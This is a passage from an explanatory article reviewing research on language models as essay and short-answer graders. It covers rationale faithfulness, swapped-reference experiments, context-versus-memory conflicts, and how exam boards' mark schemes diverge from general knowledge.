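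An explanation can also be faithful even when the scores it explains aren't worth using. SHAP can show what a trained model relied on, but the best trained model was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every transcript the median rating.

If a single justification points to particular words in the essay, deleting those words is a good test of whether it explains the mark. But an unchanged mark may only mean that the essay makes the same point elsewhere. In the two-sentence example above, deleting B changes nothing as long as A is there. Deletion also cannot test a justification about something missing, such as a counterargument, because there is nothing to delete.

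Wu and colleagues use a related method. They hide the student's answer or the mark scheme and measure how much less likely each step of the reasoning becomes. If a step is just as likely without the student's answer, it is probably a stock phrase. The method works on a single justification, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also tests only whether the reasoning depends on the student's answer, not whether the mark depends on the reasoning.

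### Comparing a model's reasons with a human's

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares seven models' reasons for their marks with those of an experienced, certified rater. The study used 30 unaltered emails that American college students had written in Chinese for an AP Chinese exam task, marked from 0 to 6. The rater gave the models examples of marked work, and each model then produced marks and rationales. The researchers converted the rationales into vectors and measured how close each was to the rater's by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

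GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's marks (QWK 0.86), but where the marks matched exactly, its rationales had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the rater's. OpenAI's o1 had a lower QWK (0.66) but a higher similarity (0.60). It seems a model can agree well with a rater on marks while giving reasons that look rather different.

For six of the seven models Hua and colleagues tested, rationales were more alike on average when the marks differed by one point than when they matched (0.62 against 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example). These differences may be noise, because most of the averages rest on 10 to 19 emails and one rests on a single email. But they don't support the paper's conclusion that rationales were more alike when the marks matched.

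The measure is also crude. Before the comparison, the researchers removed all Chinese characters, including any quotations in Chinese from students' emails. They also removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "appropriate" and "not appropriate" became the same text. High similarity therefore shows mainly that two rationales discuss the same topics. For a single justification, high similarity can show that the model's reasons resemble a human marker's, but not that those reasons produced the mark.

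### Altering the essay

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, give a more favourable picture of LLMs. They altered essays by learners of English in eight ways and checked whether the marks moved in the direction that scoring rubrics imply. The alterations included correcting every error, adding misspellings, making the language more or less complex, and shuffling the sentences.

On essays from the TOEFL, an English test, three trained BERT-type models agreed with human marks far better than GPT-4 given no examples (quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.74 against 0.38). But when the researchers shuffled the sentences across the whole essay, the trained models' marks fell by only 0.01 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-4's fell by 0.29 and GPT-3.5's by 0.42. The trained models' marks therefore depended very little on whether the essay was in a sensible order, even though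 they agreed more closely with the human marks.

The LLMs' marks responded to more of the qualities that rubrics list. Wang and colleagues describe this as closer to human experts' reasoning, but no experts marked the altered essays or gave reasons for comparison. Experts might well have disagreed with some of the changes in marks. The "more complex" versions turned plain sentences into pompous ones (in one, opening a store became "inaugurate my own boutique"), yet on the TOEFL essays they raised Llama 3 70B's marks by 1.19 points on average.

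The study also tested whether the comments reflected the alterations. GPT-4 Turbo marked original and altered essays and then wrote feedback on them. Three annotators, who could not see the essays, tried to detect the alteration from each pair of comments. They succeeded in every case where the language had become more complex and in 80% of cases where the word order had been scrambled, but in only 20% of cases where sentences had been shuffled across the essay. The comments usually didn't reveal this shuffling, even though it had affected the marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original essays were already loosely organised, so both versions received similar advice about organisation. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

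This method can test a reason that cites something missing from the essay, which deletion can't. A teacher who doubted the comment about the missing counterargument could add one and have the model mark both versions several times, since marks can vary between runs. If the mark doesn't rise, the missing counterargument probably wasn't what lowered it. If it does rise, the comment becomes more credible, although the extra length could also explain the rise.

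## What happens when the reference answer contradicts what the model learned in training?

Changing the reference answer and marking again can also show whether a grader follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had thirteen language models mark short answers against them. With wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from nearly perfect to about 50%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 rarely made this mistake.

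### Two references and two answers

The questions came from four public datasets. NQ-Open has questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, PopQA has factual questions about people and things both famous and obscure, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. The researchers used 452 questions from FreshQA and 1,000 from each of the others.

Each question had two references, the original and a swapped one, and two candidate answers for the judge to mark. For a question about what Iceland is made up of, the original reference was "volcanoes" and the swapped one was "glaciers". Language models wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and people checked the swaps and the sentences by hand. The judge should accept the sentence that matches the reference it is given and reject the other. It can get all four pairings right without knowing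 anything about Iceland, because each sentence more or less repeats one of the references.

For a random swap, the researchers took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so that a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. One swap changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. Another changed Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* to Bing Russell, an American actor.

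For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might give, such as the glaciers. Lee and colleagues kept the swap only if none of the thirteen judges, when asked, agreed it was correct. Plausible swaps are closer to a real curriculum difference, because a syllabus might prefer a simplified or outdated answer but would not choose an implausible one.

The researchers summarise the results with the reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG):

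$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^{o} - \text{ACC}^{s}$$

Here $\text{ACC}^{o}$ is the percentage of correct verdicts across both candidate answers when the judge has the original reference, and $\text{ACC}^{s}$ is the same percentage with the swapped reference. GPT-4o scored 98.5% on SciQ with the original references and 49.8% with random swaps, a gap of 48.7 points. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, since half of the answers should be rejected. GPT-4o came close to doing this with random swaps, rejecting 86.0% of the answers that matched the reference and 85.5% of those that did not.

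### Rejecting the right answer or accepting the wrong one

The table gives results for all thirteen judges on SciQ, the dataset most like school work. The last two columns show the two kinds of mistake a judge can make when its reference is plausible but false. All figures are percentages or percentage points. Some of the gaps for plausible swaps are calculated from the results for the separate pairings.

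| Judge | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps | Matching answers rejected (plausible) | Contradicting answers accepted (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 39.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 23.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 36.5 |
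| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.3 | 15.1 | 9.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.3 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 40.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Plausible swaps did much less damage than random ones. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 22.0 points on SciQ, 13.0 on NQ-Open, 10.9 on PopQA and 8.4 on FreshQA. These averages understate the problem for students whose answers match the reference, because they also include answers that contradict it, and GPT-4o still correctly rejected nearly all of those. It wrongly rejected 39.5% of matching answers on SciQ and 20.1% on FreshQA, where the drop was smallest.

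Most of the open models made the opposite mistake. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted almost every answer that matched a plausible reference, but it also accepted 59.2% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. On the oxidation question from earlier, GPT-4o's kind of mistake would deny the mark to a student who wrote "gain of oxygen", while Qwen's would give the mark to a student who wrote "loss of electrons", as many teachers would.

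Some of this leniency isn't caused by a conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. Even with the original, correct references, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 53.5%. Llama was one of the worst graders, yet its gap of 9.2 points is one of the smallest in the table. RPAG measures how much worse a judge becomes when the reference is swapped, so a judge that grades poorly with both references can have a small gap.

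### Do more capable models still do it?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable, and call it a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Their figures support this if capability is measured by model size. Under random swaps on SciQ, the gap rose from 42.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 57.6 for the 72B version, while Llama 3.1's gap fell from 48.0 points at 8B to 41.1 at 70B.

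The claim doesn't fit GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset under random swaps and at most 1.3 under plausible ones. It lost more, up to 12.2 points (on NQ-Open), when the swap changed the type of answer, for example by making "Paris" the reference for a question that asks who did something. A teacher is unlikely to write a reference like that. GPT-5 also wrote the plausible swaps, which might have given it an advantage, but it did nearly as well on the random swaps, which it did not write.

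Reasoning may be part of the explanation. Qwen 3 30B comes in one version that answers directly and another trained to reason first. Under random swaps, the reasoning version had a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the direct version. On SciQ the gaps were 13.8 and 49.3, on PopQA 1.9 and 13.0, and on FreshQA 3.8 and 28.4.

Reasoning helped the 4B version of Qwen 3 much less on SciQ, where the gap only fell from 44.3 to 40.0 points, but it changed the kind of mistake the model made. The direct version rejected 81.7% of the answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. The reasoning version usually accepted both matching and contradicting answers. It rejected only 7.3% of those that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted 76.0% of those that contradicted it.

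So size alone did not fix the problem, but some newer models largely avoided it. The Qwen comparison suggests that training models to reason helps if they are large enough. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in too many ways to tell which change helped.

### Is the judge's own knowledge the cause?

If judges fail because they rely on their own knowledge over the reference, they should do better when a swapped reference matches that knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, the dataset gives "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state, but GPT-4o answered "secularism", so "secularism" became the new reference. With these swaps, the gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared.

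This shows that judges can apply a changed reference when they agree with it, but not that they always follow their own knowledge over the reference. In these cases, the *original* reference is the one that contradicts the judge, so a judge that always followed its own beliefs would do worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. The gap would then be clearly negative, but it is close to zero. The judges may have been unsure of their answers to these questions and so willing to accept either reference.

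The strength of the belief also seems to matter. The researchers replaced the names of people in references with either very famous or obscure ones, judged by Wikipedia page views, and every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. This makes sense because a model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to confidently rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing that would rule out an obscure actor.

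The other result comes from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones, probably because training fixes changing facts less firmly in the model. This is a problem for marking, since much of what schools teach is stable.

Judges can also follow a reference that contradicts their own answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had answered incorrectly, a correct reference written by a person raised its agreement with human annotators from 0.21 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. These references included full working, which may have helped persuade the model. When models answer questions instead of judging answers, they sometimes give up correct knowledge too easily. In *FutureBench*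 (2026), o4-mini did this when a passage in its prompt contained a planted falsehood.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tried this and several other prompts with GPT-4o. Their standard prompt, a widely used template from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, already includes an instruction to compare the answer with a "gold target". The table shows the gap in percentage points for each prompt.

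| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

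The explicit instruction warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to overrule the reference with outside knowledge. This cut the gap by 9 to 15 points across the four datasets under random swaps, but by less than 2 points on every dataset under plausible swaps, which most resemble a curriculum difference. Adding worked examples in which the right verdict followed a swapped reference made the gap under plausible swaps slightly larger on all four datasets.

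On SciQ, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points under random swaps but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 under plausible ones. The pattern was similar on NQ-Open and FreshQA, but on PopQA, reasoning reduced the gap for both kinds of swap.

To find out why reasoning made things worse, the researchers read 50 examples with random swaps in which GPT-4o had been right under the standard prompt but wrong when it reasoned. In all 50, the written reasoning favoured the model's own knowledge over the reference. In the *Jungle Book* example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the mistake and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate wrong. The researchers chose only cases where the verdict had got worse, and, as the previous section explained, written reasoning does not always reveal what produced a verdict.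 Still, prompting a judge to consider what is true could lead it astray. A plausible reference may be less likely to raise that question, so the judge would just compare the answer with the reference.

Asking a model to reason also had a different effect from training it to reason. GPT-4o did worse on random swaps in SciQ when prompted to reason, while the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B did much better than the direct version. A teacher can't assume that adding "think step by step" to a prompt will give an older model the advantages of a newer one trained to reason.

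The choice of prompt also mattered. With a prompt from earlier research by Kamalloo and others, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ under plausible swaps was 44.0 points, twice as large as with the standard prompt. Even the smallest gap in the table for plausible swaps with that prompt, 11.8 points, is far above GPT-5's 1.3 with the standard prompt.

### Shouldn't a judge reject a false reference?

Reference answers do contain mistakes, so it may seem unfair to fault a judge for refusing to accept that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3, so a grader that followed it would mark every correct answer wrong.

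In another case, from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), an LLM judge was right to overrule the reference. The question was about the date of an event mentioned in a conversation, and the reference gave a weekday that did not fit. Two human annotators followed the reference and marked a correct answer wrong. The judge marked it right and pointed out the inconsistency. But the conversation was in the prompt, so the judge could check the reference against it instead of relying on what the model had learned in training.

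Lee and colleagues reply that a reference-based judge's job is to follow the reference, even if it disagrees. This is a good reply for marking, because a grader usually can't tell from the prompt whether a surprising reference is a typing error or the teacher's deliberate choice. If the grader suspects an error, it should say so rather than silently mark students down, so that the teacher can correct the reference for the whole class.

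GPT-4o's results also don't look like those of a judge that corrects bad references, because such a judge would accept the true answer. Under plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of the answers that matched the false reference, but it also rejected 93.7% of the true ones. On at least 33% of the questions, then, a student would have lost the mark with either answer. The objection works better for Qwen 2.5 72B, which usually accepted the true answer.

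A judge can also follow a reference too closely when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge a reference for checking summaries led it to flag correct sentences as errors. A grader that treats a reference essay as the only acceptable one would make the same mistake.

### From factual questions to student work

The experiment used factual questions with one short answer each. It included no student work, partial marks or rubric, and Lee and colleagues warn that it does not show whether judges behave the same way on other tasks. Language models wrote the answers, and each one plainly matched one reference. Real answers are often vaguer, which could give a grader more room to rely on its own knowledge.

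However, every swapped reference was false, while a curriculum's answer is often a simplification that is true within limits. A model that rejects "glaciers" might still accept "gain of oxygen". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge can overrule its reference, but a poor guide to how often this would happen in a particular course.

How often a judge ignores the reference also depends on how often the two disagree, so the failure may be rare with ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat*. That verdict was defensible, because the question was ambiguous and the answer was correct on a more obvious reading.

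No one seems to have repeated the swapped-reference experiment with models newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The closest recent result is encouraging. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 4,530 answers to questions about solar cell research. Its verdicts were right 99.4% of the time with the reference answers and 84.9% of the time without them. With the references, it rejected 2.3% of correct answers. The much smaller Qwen3-14B, also given the references, rejected 16.6% of correct answers and was right 88.4% of the time.

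But Han and colleagues calculated their references from a database of 45,441 experimental records. A model is unlikely to have learned a firm answer for, say, the median efficiency of a certain group of solar cells, so the references had little to contradict. The study shows that a recent model can apply a reference very accurately, but not that it would do so when the reference contradicts what it learned in training.

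Two other studies from 2026 suggest that what judges learned in training can still affect their marks. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, studied models that rate how persuasive a text is. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the judge gave an inflated rating linked to its prior beliefs. They also report the same problem when models assess essay quality.

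*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests a task closer to marking with a rubric. The researchers reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but left the descriptions unchanged, so a low number now meant good work. A judge that followed the descriptions would give each answer the same level as before. After the researchers converted the scores back to the original scale, agreement did not improve in any of the 35 combinations of judge and test, and it often fell by more than the judges' ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop of any judge on three of the tests. Models may have learned in training that higher numbers mean better work, and some seem to keep applying this even when the rubric defines the numbers differently.

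## Why does a model put its own knowledge before the text it is given?

The swapped-reference test grew out of earlier research on question answering. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced it with another answer. In their example, the altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that the US fought Germany in the First World War. They summarised this tendency as a memorisation ratio:

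$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the swapped one. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio for Google's T5 models rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for such questions and 1.5% for questions whose answers had not appeared in training, which suggests that the models were recalling answers rather than misreading the passages.

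Later experiments had less consistent results, and in some, models followed almost any well-written passage. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the task and in how the prompt presents the conflict.

### Tasks that need knowledge

*Task Matters* varied the task. For each of six models, the researchers found questions on which the model consistently endorsed one answer. They then gave it a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model's answer was that debris from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

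The table shows how two of the models scored on three tasks: copying out the sentence that answers the question, answering only from the passage, and answering only from the model's own knowledge. The copying scores measure word overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Absurd conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
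| Mistral-7B, copying | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B, own knowledge only | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, copying | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own knowledge only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

When a passage conflicted with the models' own knowledge, they copied it just as well but scored lower on the other two tasks. They drew on their own knowledge when they should have used only the passage, and on the passage when they should have ignored it. So they mix the two sources even when told to use only one, rather than simply preferring one or the other. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, lost about 31 points on the passage-only task when the passage was absurd.

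The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In a supplementary test with three strengths of instruction, Mistral-7B did better on the passage-only task when the passage plausibly contradicted the model's own knowledge (57.5 against 44.8 with neutral wording). This is the opposite of the main result, although the paper concludes that the pattern held.

Adding an explanation of why the passage was right raised Qwen's passage-only score under plausible conflict from 70.2 to 85.5. Across the models, repeating the passage worked about as well as explaining it, or better. Mark schemes usually state an accepted answer once and give no reason for it.

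### Which kind of task is marking?

Checking an answer against a reference could be almost as mechanical as copying. If the mark scheme accepts "gain of oxygen" and the student wrote exactly that, the grader needs no chemistry. Recognising a paraphrase, such as "picks up oxygen atoms", is more like the passage-only task. To apply a criterion such as "explains the main causes of the war", the grader must know something about the war, unless the scheme lists the causes.

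If marking follows the same pattern as these tasks, a conflict between the model's knowledge and the text it is given should do less harm on closed questions than on open ones. But even on closed questions, models may do more than compare the answer with the reference, since GPT-4o rejected many answers that plainly repeated a swapped reference.

*Task Matters* includes a small test of GPT-4o as a judge on 50 examples. The prompt told it not to fact-check and to assume that the reference was correct. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79 by Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one example, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response gave the same answer but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice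 was dangerous.

Fifty examples are too few to measure the gap precisely, and GPT-4o's training to avoid endorsing harmful advice may explain the toothache verdict better than its knowledge of dentistry. The paper also warns that newer models may be worse judges, partly because GPT-5.2's score fell sharply on the own-knowledge task. That drop suggests the opposite, because GPT-5.2 lost those points by following passages it should have ignored, and a judge with the same habit would follow its reference. GPT-5.2's losses on the passage-only task are a better reason for concern.

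### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they put models in three different situations, or regimes:

- The prompt contains a document, and nothing brings the model's own answer into play. The framework predicts that the quality of the document matters most, so a coherent one usually wins.
- The model's own answer competes with the document, for example because the model has already stated it. Here the outcome should depend mainly on how firmly the model learned the fact.
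- The task determines which source to use. This should matter more than anything else.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, each with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well a model would know each subject. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

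| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | After stating its own answer, obscure subjects | After stating its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

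When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five almost always did. The effect of instructions is the best-supported part of the framework, because the questions and false sentences stayed the same when the instructions changed.

The other parts are weaker. Every document was a single blunt sentence, so the experiment did not test whether quality matters. The models stated their own answer before they saw the document, but the prompt then told them that a new source disagreed. This drew attention to the conflict, so the drop in the middle columns may not come from the earlier answer alone. Fame is also only a rough measure of what a model knows, since the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

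The near-perfect adherence to the document seems to contradict the passage-only results in *Task Matters*. A likely explanation is that a model can answer from a one-sentence document by copying a name, and copying is the task on which performance did not fall when the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge.

None of these models marked anything, so applying the framework to marking is an inference. A marking prompt tells the model to use the rubric, which should lead it to follow the rubric over its own knowledge. GPT-5 behaved this way with swapped references, but GPT-4o did not. If a grader works out its own answer before looking at the reference, that answer may compete with the reference and make the grader more likely to rely on memory. This could explain why GPT-4o did worse on random swaps when it reasoned step by step, though other explanations fit too.

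Researchers also disagree about which facts are hardest to override. In Jeripity Venkata's data, a subject's fame predicted resistance to the document, but the number of edits to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, did not. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports instead that a fact's changeability was the better predictor, and that models were harder to persuade about changeable facts. The swapped-reference study found the opposite for judges, whose accuracy fell most on stable facts. Most school facts are stable and widely known, so it matters which result carries over to marking.

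### Long rubrics and course packs

Teachers may want to give a grader the whole syllabus or a course pack as well as the mark scheme. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) found that such extra text could make a model rely more on its memory. They asked two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, about names that several people share. For example, Mistral associated the name Wang Nan with a table tennis player, but the passage in the prompt might describe a speed skater of the same name. They then surrounded the passage with more and more irrelevant text.

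As the prompt grew, the models increasingly gave the answer they had learned in training. Llama scored up to 10 points lower with conflicting passages than with agreeing ones. The conflicting passages were true descriptions of a different real person, so they resemble a local curriculum more than the false swapped references do.

However, a course pack is relevant text, and it may repeat the local definition several times, which could help. The effect of length also varies between models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about capitals, such as that London is the capital of Poland. Adding about a hundred words of unrelated prose between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older model. The same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 28 points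 in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral 3 models.

All 31 models were more likely to follow the false statement when a coherent passage elaborated on it. But rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 points, so testing a grader with one prompt gives only weak evidence of how it would behave with another.

The text after a definition may also affect whether a model follows it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested a model on prompts that explicitly redefined a word. The new definition influenced how the model completed sentences, but a single later sentence could weaken or even reverse the effect. If grading models behave similarly, a definition at the start of a mark scheme could have less effect when later parts use the word in its ordinary sense.

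### How training produces the preference

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models rely on memory at all. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, so they could control every fact the models saw.

A model trained on documents that stated each fact only once learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt. When the documents repeated each fact in different words, the model learned to do both, because it could use the first mention to predict the second. If the prompt contradicted what this model had learned in training, it followed the prompt, even about people whose facts it could recall well.

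The researchers then made 1% of the facts wrong at their first mention. The model still followed the prompt early in training, but it came to prefer memory once it had learned the facts. Training rewards correct predictions of the next word, and copying the first mention now gave the wrong answer about 1% of the time, so memory became the better source once the model's recall was more reliable than that.

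As a side effect, the model became worse at using prompts about people it had never seen, and its accuracy on them fell to 31.5%. When some people appeared far more often in the training data than others, accuracy was 84.0%, probably because the model still needed the prompt for the rare people throughout training. This model mostly relied on memory for people it had seen often and on the prompt for those it had seen rarely.

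Ordinary web text also repeats facts, contains mistakes and mentions some things far more than others. By this account, a model should find it hard to follow a rubric that differs from the textbook definition of oxidation, because it has seen that definition so often that it recalls it very reliably. A rule such as "accept only answers that name two sources" should be easier to follow, because the model has no competing fact to recall. This is also an extrapolation from question answering.

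Kim and colleagues found a similar shift from prompt to memory in Pythia, whose developers released copies from throughout its training. By the end of training, the largest version tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, gave the memorised capital in 86.8% of conflicts and the one in the prompt in 5.3%. The researchers could not vary the training data of a model this large, so the evidence for the same cause is only correlational.

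Larger models generally showed a stronger preference for memory, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collected tasks on which models get worse as they grow, lists a preference for memorised text as one of four likely causes. But later training can outweigh size. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, the same Pythia model gave the memorised capital in only 18.3% of conflicts and followed the prompt in 77.7%.

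The direction of this change depends on the developer's methods. Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training lowered the rate of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models. A school therefore can't tell from a model's size, or from its being instruction-tuned, whether it will put the mark scheme first.

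## How do local curricula differ from general knowledge, and does the difference distort real marking?

Exam boards write many rules that a model could not work out from general knowledge, and some that contradict it. It is much less clear how often these rules cause LLM graders to mark incorrectly. In a large English trial, the best models agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, while an Estonian trial had more mixed results. Neither trial separated out the answers on which the curriculum and general knowledge disagree.

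### What official mark schemes ask for

Some marking rules simplify the subject. In Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for an International GCSE biology paper, a student earns a mark for describing a gene as a section of DNA that codes for a specific protein. Biologists also recognise genes that produce RNA but no protein, so a grader applying university biology might call the definition incomplete.

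The scheme also sets how much detail an answer needs. On immunity, it accepts "white blood cells" as the source of antibodies, so students don't have to name lymphocytes. But a student who tries to be more exact and writes that phagocytes release antibodies gets no credit for it.

Other rules are stricter than general knowledge because they require particular terms. A student can earn a mark for writing that mitochondria release energy, but examiners must ignore "produces energy", presumably because cells cannot create energy. A student who names nitrogen instead of nitrate as a mineral that plants need doesn't get that mark, though "nitrogen for amino acids" still earns the mark for the function. "No oxygen" earns a mark as a reason why roots struggle in waterlogged soil, but "no air" does not. Someone who hadn't read the scheme would probably accept all three rejected phrases.

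A curriculum can also prescribe a method. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2 mathematics test mark schemes* (2026), for 11-year-olds in England, give two marks for the correct answer to 457 × 46. A pupil with a wrong answer can get one mark only by using formal long multiplication with no more than one arithmetic error. A pupil who multiplies 400 and 57 by 46 separately and makes one slip in the addition would get nothing, although the method is sound. This rule concerns what pupils should have been taught rather than whether the mathematics works, since any appropriate method can earn the method mark on the reasoning papers of the same test. The agency's *2026 KS2 mathematics mark scheme amendments MLP and braille* (2026) also drop the formal method requirement for visually impaired pupils.

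Notation and grading scales vary too. The English test rejects a comma as a decimal point, although this is standard in much of Europe. In the national school-leaving exam described in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. Some models might have trouble with this scale, since judges performed badly when researchers reversed the numbers on a rubric.

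Finally, exam boards give command words such as "explain" and "discuss" their own meanings. The NSW Government's *Glossary of key words*, written for the school-leaving exams in New South Wales (the Higher School Certificate, or HSC), defines "explain" as relating cause and effect, making relationships evident, and providing why or how. The NSW Department of Education's *Glossary of key terms* likewise teaches students to look for a cause and its effect. On this definition, a student who lists accurate facts without connecting them has not explained anything. But the HSC glossary also says only that "explain" *may* require cause and effect, and it warns teachers against rigid interpretations.

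Western Australia's curriculum authority, SCSA, uses the same definition of "explain" in its *Glossary of key words used in the formulation of questions*. The two states differ on "evaluate", which in New South Wales includes making a judgement based on criteria and in Western Australia means ascertaining a value or appraising carefully. A model trained on both glossaries could easily mix up the two definitions.

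### Standards that nobody wrote down

Even a detailed mark scheme leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement. The Standards and Testing Agency warns that unlisted answers may be acceptable and that most questions have unacceptable answers that it does not list. Pearson Edexcel adds "eq", for "equivalent", to most of its marking points, and tells examiners who are in doubt to consult their team leader, which an LLM grader working from a single prompt cannot do.

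Examiners fill some of these gaps from experience. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that examiners for the Thai bar exam have an official regulation for marking essays out of 10, but supplement it with what they learned in training and from earlier exams. A model given only the regulation lacks that part of the standard.

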